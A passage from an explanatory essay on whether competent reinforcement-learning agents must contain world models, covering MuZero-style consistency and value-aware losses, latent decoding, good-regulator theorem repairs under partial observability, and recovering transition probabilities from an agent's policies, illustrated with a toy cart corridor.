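A constant encoder could satisfy this condition perfectly, just as the one-state quotient satisfies the homomorphism equations. To avoid this, training adjusts the imagined latent towards the encoded one, but not the reverse. The reward, value and policy losses also penalise a constant encoder wherever their targets differ between states.

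Ye and colleagues report that the consistency loss is "critical in most environments" with large observations and limited data. After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero's scores on a set of Atari games had a mean of 194.3% of human performance and a median of 109.0%. These scores reflect three changes to MuZero, so they don't isolate the effect of the consistency loss. Guei and colleagues trained four pairs of agents on Breakout, and the agents in each pair differed only in whether they used such a loss. They saw no clear trend in the scores, which averaged 371 with the loss and 350 without it. In 2025, Voelcker and colleagues found that agents trained without a similar loss made little progress at controlling a simulated humanoid body. So training latents to match seems to help most when rewards and values provide a poor signal. But all these scores measure performance, not how closely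 the transitions match.

In a random environment, matching latents can conflict with matching values. Suppose the latent is the cart's position and the corridor has a fourth command, "jolt", which throws a cart from the centre to −1 or 1 with equal probability and does nothing elsewhere. A deterministic dynamics function minimises the average squared distance to the next encoding by predicting 0, halfway between the two outcomes. The value at 0 is 10, but the value at both −1 and 1 is 9. A planner would therefore rate "jolt" at $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, as good as "stay", although its true value is 9.1. Voelcker and colleagues show that the two losses have the same optimum only if the value function is affine in the latent (linear plus a constant), and the corridor's value function is not affine because it peaks at the centre.

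### Losses for models with random predictions

If the dynamics function makes random predictions instead, the loss itself needs correcting. Voelcker and colleagues classify value-aware losses by the number of imagined steps, $m$, and the number of real steps, $b$, that the target includes before it relies on a value estimate. They call a loss calibrated if minimising it also minimises the error one cares about. With deterministic models, all the losses in the table are calibrated, but with random models only ordinary value learning is:

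| Loss | What it trains | Problem with a random model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m \ge 1$, $b = 0$ | the model | favours too little variance | subtract an estimate of the variance |
| $m \ge 1$, $b \ge 1$ (MuZero's) | the model and the value function | also blurs the values of different states | correct the model's loss and train the value function separately |
| $m = 0$, $b \ge 1$ (ordinary value learning) | the value function | none | none needed |

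The blurring occurs because a sampled prediction and the observed outcome may be different outcomes of the same chance event. In the corridor where the agent earns a reward whenever the lamp is on, "on" is worth 5.5 and "off" is worth 4.5. Even when a perfect stochastic model predicts "on", the real lamp is off half the time. Training therefore compares the value of "on" with 5.5 and 4.5 equally often, so the best fit is 5, and the same is true for "off". Subtracting the variance ensures only that the average over both settings is right, so the value function needs its own loss.

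Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on 1,000 small, randomly generated decision processes with known rewards and a fixed policy. The corrected loss gave the smallest errors in that policy's values unless the transitions were nearly deterministic. They also tested it on seven tasks with simulated humanoid and dog bodies. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks even though the simulator is deterministic, so their advantage can't come from reproducing real randomness. The experiments on small processes test whether values are preserved for one stated policy. The scores on the simulated bodies, like those on Atari, don't directly test either of the stronger properties.

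### What decoding a latent can show

Guei and colleagues trained a decoder together with MuZero to turn latents back into observations. In Go and Gomoku, the decoder mostly recovered the stones from encodings of familiar positions, even after a few imagined moves, but the decoded boards were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, errors grew faster, particularly for small moving objects.

If a decoder recovers a feature from an encoding, the encoder must distinguish states in which that feature differs. If the decoder also recovers the real next board from an imagined latent, the model has correctly predicted the part of the transition visible on the board. Values alone don't provide this evidence about transitions. But the decoder's loss also trained the encoder, so these results don't show that MuZero's own loss would have put the same information in the latent.

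Decoding also doesn't show that the agent uses the information. Guei and colleagues trained agents on Breakout with different weights on the decoder's loss. At a weight of 1, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong, yet one of the agents with this weight scored 384, the highest of the eight they compared. At weights of 25 and 35, the pictures were much better and the scores were between 331 and 367.

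A failure to decode something doesn't show that it is missing from the latents, either. In Breakout, the player returns a ball with a paddle, but the ball was often absent from the decoded pictures even before any imagined steps. The agent still scored 359, which would be hard to do without some information about the ball's position. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

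Some imagined latents correspond to no real game state. In one Gomoku search, the model imagined White completing a row of five after Black had already won. Boards decoded from latents past the end of the game were blurred, but the values still favoured Black. Across 500 games, values remained accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end, where there are no real transitions for the model to preserve.

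## When a regulator must keep more than one decision needs

Relation (8) requires the regulator's event to be a function of the system's state. An agent that sees only part of the state has to compute its latent from a history, and two different histories can end in the same state.

Suppose the lamp in the step-by-step corridor is the only source of light, so the agent sees the cart only while the lamp is on. The cart is equally likely to start at any of the five positions. In one history, the lamp is on at first, the agent sees the cart at position 2 and commands "left", and the lamp goes out. In another, the lamp is off from the start and the cart starts at position 1. Both histories end in the same state, with the cart at position 1 and the lamp off. After the first history, the agent can work out where the cart is, so its latent can record position 1, and the best command is "left". After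 the second, the agent has no information about the position. "Left" and "right" are then equally good by symmetry, and both are slightly better than "stay", because repeated moves in one direction push the cart towards a wall, which narrows down where it can be.

No optimal agent satisfies relation (8) in this corridor. If the agent chooses "right" when it has no information, it gives two commands for position 1. If it chooses "left", it gives two commands for position −1, where an agent that has worked out the cart's position must command "right".

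### Histories and posteriors

One repair is to count the history as part of the system. Relation (8) then holds for every agent that computes its latent from the history by a fixed rule, even if that rule was chosen at random, so the relation rules out almost no agents.

A better repair replaces the state with the posterior, the probability distribution over states given the history $h$:

$$b_h(s) = P(S_t = s \mid h).$$

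After the first history the posterior gives position 1 a probability of 1, and after the second it gives each position 0.2. The two commands for one state are now commands for two different posteriors. When the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, the posterior becomes

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that one rescales the numbers to add up to 1. The old posterior, the action and the observation are all one needs to compute the new posterior, so the map from histories to posteriors preserves transitions. The posterior is also sufficient for optimal control.

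The repair changes what the regulator is supposed to be a model of. A posterior depends on what the regulator has observed and on the starting probabilities, as well as on where the cart is. The repair also fails for some agents that work well enough, such as the one that senses only bumps and turns round at the left-hand wall. If that agent has moved left four times without a bump, the cart must have started at 2 and now be at −2. The agent commands "left" again, feels the bump and commands "right". Its command changes after the bump even though the posterior stays the same. An optimal agent would have turned round without waiting for the bump.

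A posterior can also be more detailed than the agent needs, distinguishing hidden states that make no difference to anything the agent will observe. The quotient Nixon builds from a family of controllers avoids this. It is exact if the objective depends only on actions and observations, but only a looser bound applies if the reward depends on the hidden state. In a standard test problem, where the agent must guess which of two doors hides a tiger, that bound is too loose to be informative.

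### A memory between two rounds of data

johnswentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator sees some data $x$ instead of the system's state $s$, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. For each $x$ it solves

$$\max_{r} \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\, u(s,r),$$

where $u(s,r)$ is the utility of the outcome. The data enter this problem only through the posterior $P(s \mid x)$. If two observations give the same posterior, the regulator faces the same problem twice and has no reason to answer differently. The simplest optimal regulator's response is therefore a function of the posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a follow-up post, restates this result with chance allowed in more places.

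johnswentworth wasn't sure whether the result also holds for entropy, where the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to others. A short argument shows that it does. Suppose a regulator answers two observations with the same posterior by $r_1$ and $r_2$. Compare it with a regulator that uses $r_1$ for both and one that uses $r_2$ for both. The original regulator's outcome distribution is a weighted average of the other two, and the entropy of an average is never lower than both of the entropies that go into it. So at least one of the uniform regulators does as well as the original or better.

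This first step still allows constant rules, and it doesn't show that the regulator computes a posterior internally. The second step adds a memory. The regulator receives data $x$, stores a summary $m$, and then receives further data $y$. The data $y$ determine which game it is playing, meaning which utility function applies. The regulator must respond without access to $x$.

In a small version of the one-shot corridor, the cart is at −1 or 1. A dim sensor gives one of three equally common readings, after which the chance that the cart is at 1 is 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9. The regulator then learns which of two games it is playing. In the plain game it earns 1 if the cart finishes at the centre. The hazard game is the same, except that finishing at the left-hand wall costs 3. If $p$ is the chance that the cart is at 1, "drive left" is worth $p$ in the plain game and $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$ in the hazard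 game. "Drive right" is worth $1-p$ in both, and "stay" is worth 0. "Drive left" is therefore best above $p = 0.5$ in the plain game and above $p = 0.8$ in the hazard game:

| Chance that the cart is at 1 | Plain game | Hazard game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | right | right |
| 0.6 | left | right |
| 0.9 | left | left |

If the game is always the plain one, the memory needs only two values, one for each command, and the readings 0.6 and 0.9 can share a value. If the game is always the hazard one, two values are again enough, but they group the readings differently. When either game may follow, the three readings require three different plans, so each reading needs its own value. The smallest sufficient memory then stores 1.58 bits instead of 0.92.

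The general proof follows the same pattern. A plan assigns a response to every possible $y$. Assume that each posterior has a unique best plan. Two observations with the same posterior then have the same best plan, so the smallest sufficient memory doesn't separate them. Assume also that the set of games is "sufficiently rich", meaning that any two different posteriors have different best responses in at least one game. Two observations with different posteriors then have different best plans, so the memory must separate them. Two observations therefore produce the same memory exactly when they have the same posterior, and in this sense the memory is isomorphic to the posterior.

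Each condition excludes a way to avoid storing the posterior:

- The regulator must be optimal. If it merges the readings 0.2 and 0.6 and the two games are equally common, it can drive right after both readings and lose only about 0.03 on average.
- The data must arrive in two rounds. If the regulator learned the game together with the reading, it could choose a command immediately and would have nothing else to store.
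- Memory must be costly. Suppose the sensor shows the middle reading sometimes in red and sometimes in blue, and the colour means nothing. A regulator with free memory could store the colour as well.
- The games must be rich enough. The plain game alone can't separate 0.6 from 0.9, and neither game can separate 0.85 from 0.95. That would take a third game, with a threshold between them.

An isomorphic memory need not contain the probabilities themselves. It could hold just the labels 1, 2 and 3, and no one could tell from the label 2 alone that it stands for a probability of 0.6. The regulator's plans narrow down the posterior, since a regulator that drives left in the plain game and right in the hazard game must have a posterior between 0.5 and 0.8. The evidence about the posterior is therefore in the memory and the plans together.

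When the first observation reveals the state exactly, each posterior assigns probability 1 to a single state. With rich enough games, the smallest sufficient memory is then a copy of the state, which is the identity function again. The new theorem explains why the regulator needs this copy, but it still doesn't provide a rule for what happens next. In the discussion under the post, johnswentworth said a more promising question was when a regulator's model mirrors the system's structure as well as its input-output behaviour.

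### Every position as a target

In the original step-by-step corridor, where the agent sees the whole state, one can enrich the task by making each position the target in turn. The agent earns 1 for every step that the cart spends at the target, and nothing elsewhere. The best policy is always to move towards the target and stay there:

| Position | Target −2 | Target −1 | Target 0 | Target 1 | Target 2 |
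|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | stay | right | right | right | right |
| −1 | left | stay | right | right | right |
| 0 | left | left | stay | right | right |
| 1 | left | left | left | stay | right |
| 2 | left | left | left | left | stay |

Each column alone separates the positions into at most three groups, but no two rows are the same. If the agent must store what it needs before it learns the target, its memory has to distinguish all five positions. The targets −1 and 1 would be enough to require this, because their columns give every position a different pair of commands.

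The agent still doesn't need to remember the lamp setting. When it is at a wall that is also the target, driving into the wall is as good as staying, so it could choose between them based on the lamp, but this would require extra memory and gain nothing. With the smallest sufficient memory, the five tasks together produce the same partition as the bisimulation quotient, although no condition on transitions was imposed. Adding a game that rewards "left" when the stored lamp setting was "on" and "right" when it was "off" would force the memory to include the lamp as well. The agent would then need to separate all ten states, even though it still couldn't influence the lamp.

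A regulator can separate the states without encoding the transitions. If the cart's wheels stick, so that each attempted move succeeds with probability $q$, the commands in the table are the same for every $q$ above 0. Someone who knew all five policies couldn't tell whether moves always succeed or succeed one time in ten.

The policies do show which way each command moves the cart. The mirrored corridor gives a planner the right commands for target 0 but fails for target 1. At the centre, a planner using it would command "left" because the model predicts that the cart will arrive at 1, but the real cart would go to −1. Adding targets therefore rules out the mirrored model but does not determine the success rate.

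### Goals that depend on probabilities

Richens and colleagues close this gap by using a different kind of goal. They assume a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the full state, and its policy is deterministic but may depend on the history and the goal.

A basic goal is to bring about one of a chosen set of state-action pairs now, at the next step, or eventually. A full goal consists of one or more alternative sequences of basic goals, and its depth is the number of basic goals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

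An agent's policy reveals little about transition probabilities when its goal is only to reach a state eventually. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example much like the corridor. Five states lie in a row, and the agent can move left or right, though either move can fail. At either end, the outward move is a shortcut back to the centre. A policy that uses the shortcuts and one that walks back both reach the centre eventually with probability 1, so both are optimal. But suppose the agent starts at the centre and its goal is to reach an end and then be at the centre at the very next step. Always going left succeeds with the probability that a left move works, and always going right with the probability that a right move works, so the better choice shows which probability is larger.

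Richens and colleagues turn such comparisons into a measurement. To estimate the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, they offer the agent two alternatives:

1. Take action $a$ first. Then try $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N$ times, and reach $s'$ on at most $k$ of those tries.
2. Take a different action $b$ first. Then make the same $N$ tries, and reach $s'$ on more than $k$ of them.

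Because all states are connected, the agent can return to $s$ after every try. The number of successes $X$ in $N$ tries therefore has a binomial distribution. The best chance of success is $P(X \le k)$ for the first alternative and $P(X > k)$ for the second. The agent's first action shows which one it has chosen. As $k$ rises from 0 to $N$, an optimal agent switches from the second alternative to the first near the median of $X$, which is close to $NP$. Dividing the switching point by $N$ gives an estimate of $P$.

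In the corridor with sticking wheels and no lamp, suppose $N = 10$ and the transition in question is "left" from position 1 to the centre. If moves succeed 80% of the time, there is a 32% chance of at most seven successes and a 62% chance of at most eight. The agent switches at $k = 8$, so the estimate is 0.8. If moves succeed half the time, it switches at $k = 5$, and the estimate is 0.5. The agent's policies for the five targets would be the same in both corridors.

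The procedure uses goals of depth $2N + 1$. In terms of depth $n$, the theorem guarantees

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the corridor with an 80% success rate, an optimal agent and ten tries, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.13. Lowering that bound to 0.01 takes 1,600 tries, or goals of depth 3,201. If the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal one, reaching the same bound takes twice as many tries. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have a policy that encodes accurate probabilities, provided its failure rate doesn't get worse for very long goals. Rare transitions are an exception. With 1,600 tries and an optimal agent, the error bound for a transition of probability 0.001 is about 0.0008, nearly as large as the probability itself.

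These goals are defined over full states. If the lamp is part of the state, one goal might be to command "stay" ten times at position 1 with the lamp off and have the lamp come on at most five times. A competent agent's choices then reveal the lamp's probabilities too, although the lamp has no effect on steering. So whether the lamp belongs in the model depends on the goals, not on the corridor.

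### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also consider myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent chooses the action most likely to lead to a desired state. They prove that its optimal policy cannot be used to bound any single transition probability. This is because all actions might have the same effects, and then any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

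They conclude that no procedure can even partly determine the probabilities from a myopic policy. That is true of each probability taken separately, but the policy still gives information about how the probabilities compare. If a myopic agent at position 1 chooses "left" in order to reach the centre, then "left" must be at least as likely to get there as "right", which rules out a corridor with its controls reversed. The agent's choices only compare one action's probability with another's. The longer goals provide a scale for each probability, because the agent has to compare "at most $k$ successes" with "more than $k$" for many values of $k$.

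### Tests and extensions

The experiments used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Richens and colleagues trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simpler procedure that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The mean error was:

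| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee empty, yet the procedure's estimates were still fairly accurate. However, every agent had learned an explicit table of transition probabilities and planned with it. The experiments therefore show that the procedure can recover such a table from behaviour, but they don't show that an agent trained without one would acquire it. The errors stop falling at greater depths, presumably because the estimates can't be more accurate than the agent's own table.

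The theorem makes the substantial assumption that the agent's policy is deterministic. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that choose at random, but only for failure rates below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives meets the requirement for a failure rate of one half, yet its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The best chances for the two alternatives add up to 1, so this agent can succeed exactly half the time whatever those probabilities are. Below that failure rate, the agent must favour the likelier alternative once the two chances differ enough. At a failure rate of 0.1, for instance, it must choose the likelier alternative more than half the time whenever that alternative's chance exceeds about 0.56.

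Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals that the agent must master. In the original procedure with ten tries, the two alternatives together contain 1,024 sequences, one for every order of successes and failures. A version with two sequences per goal can estimate the probabilities with an error of order $(\log n)/n$. The paper also extends the theorem to partly observed environments, a case Richens and colleagues had left open.

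More basically, an observer has to know that the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent lacks the required competence in the real environment, the same policy would be competent in some different environment, so its choices don't identify the real transitions. Suppose an agent behaves optimally for a corridor where moves succeed half the time, but its cart's moves actually succeed 80% of the time. With ten tries it switches at $k = 5$, so an observer would estimate a success rate of 0.5. At that point the agent bets on at most five successes, which has a 3% chance, instead of more than five, which has a 97% chance. Only its poor results would show that the estimate is wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure can recover an agent's own picture of its environment, assuming the agent acts consistently with that picture.

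The theorem shows only that a competent agent's policy encodes the probabilities, not that the agent uses them to plan. Like value equivalence, and unlike relation (8), this result concerns a whole table. The observer computes the table from the agent's responses to many goals, and no single latent has to contain it.

### Choosing actions and predicting values

Yamin and colleagues study what the memory itself must contain. Their agent faces one of several environments and isn't told which. Suppose a corridor's controls may be reversed, and a light at position 2 is on only if they are. The cart starts in a loading bay, from which every command takes it to position 2. A good agent then moves it to position 1, where the two versions of the corridor look the same but require opposite commands, so the agent must remember whether the light was on.

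Their first theorem makes this precise for agents that are nearly optimal in both environments. It bounds the total variation distance between the agent's memories in the two environments, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never coincide:

$$\mathrm{TV} \;\ge\; 1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\Delta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most value the agent loses in either environment, and $\rho$ is the lowest probability that a sufficiently good policy reaches the critical state at time $t_i$. $\Delta$ is the gap in value between the right actions and the others. In the example, the cart arrives at position 1 after two steps, and the gap is $9 - 8.1 = 0.9$. If the agent loses at most 0.05, we can take $\rho = 0.9$, and the distance is at least 0.85. An optimal agent's memories must be completely separate.

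The theorem requires the memory to distinguish environments only where the decision differs. If the two corridors differ only in how often the wheels stick, the best commands are the same, so the memory need not distinguish them. To recover transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues add probe goals and assume that the memory is sufficient to predict their values. A simple probe gives a reward of 1 if the next state is $s'$ and no reward after that step. The value of action $a$ for this goal is $p(s' \mid s,a)$, so a memory that predicts the values for all such probes also predicts the transition probabilities.

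The assumption nearly contains the conclusion, but it helps explain the result about myopic agents. Both cases involve goals that look one step ahead. Choosing the best action for such a goal only requires knowing which probability is largest, while predicting its value requires the probability itself. So forcing a memory to store the probabilities takes a richer set of tasks if the memory only has to support choices than if it has to support predictions.

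### Adding tasks and adding functions

Adding tasks resembles enlarging the sets of policies and functions in value equivalence. Each new task can rule out memories or transition tables that were compatible with good performance on the earlier tasks, but it can't add new ones. Some tasks rule out nothing, just as constant functions rule out nothing in value equivalence. For example, a game with the same best response in every state doesn't require the regulator to distinguish between states.

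The five targets show where the resemblance ends. With sticking wheels, the optimal value at distance $d$ from the target is $10\beta^{d}$, where

$$\beta = \frac{0.9\,q}{1 - 0.9\,(1-q)}.$$

This gives five linearly independent value functions, one for each target. If a model with the right rewards agrees with the environment on the Bellman updates of all five functions under every policy, its probabilities for the cart's moves between positions must be exactly right, including the success rate $q$. Only its predictions about the lamp are unconstrained. But the five optimal policies are the same for every $q$, so a model that only has to give the right commands can have any success rate.

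The reason is that values constrain the transition rule through equations, while choices constrain it only through inequalities. Under value equivalence with known rewards, a finite number of suitable functions determines the transition rule exactly. An agent's choice shows only that one option is at least as good as another, so a finite number of choices usually confines a probability to an interval. In Richens and colleagues' procedure, the interval shrinks as the goals get longer.

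Adding policies also differs from adding tasks. In a corridor without rewards, two models can match on the value of every policy and still differ in their transitions. A new task changes the reward, which can make a previously irrelevant transition matter.

Finally, value equivalence compares models that an agent can plan with, but an agent can succeed on a rich set of tasks without one. A very long list of commands, one for every goal and history, could meet the theorem's conditions without containing any transition probabilities, although an observer could calculate all of them from the list.
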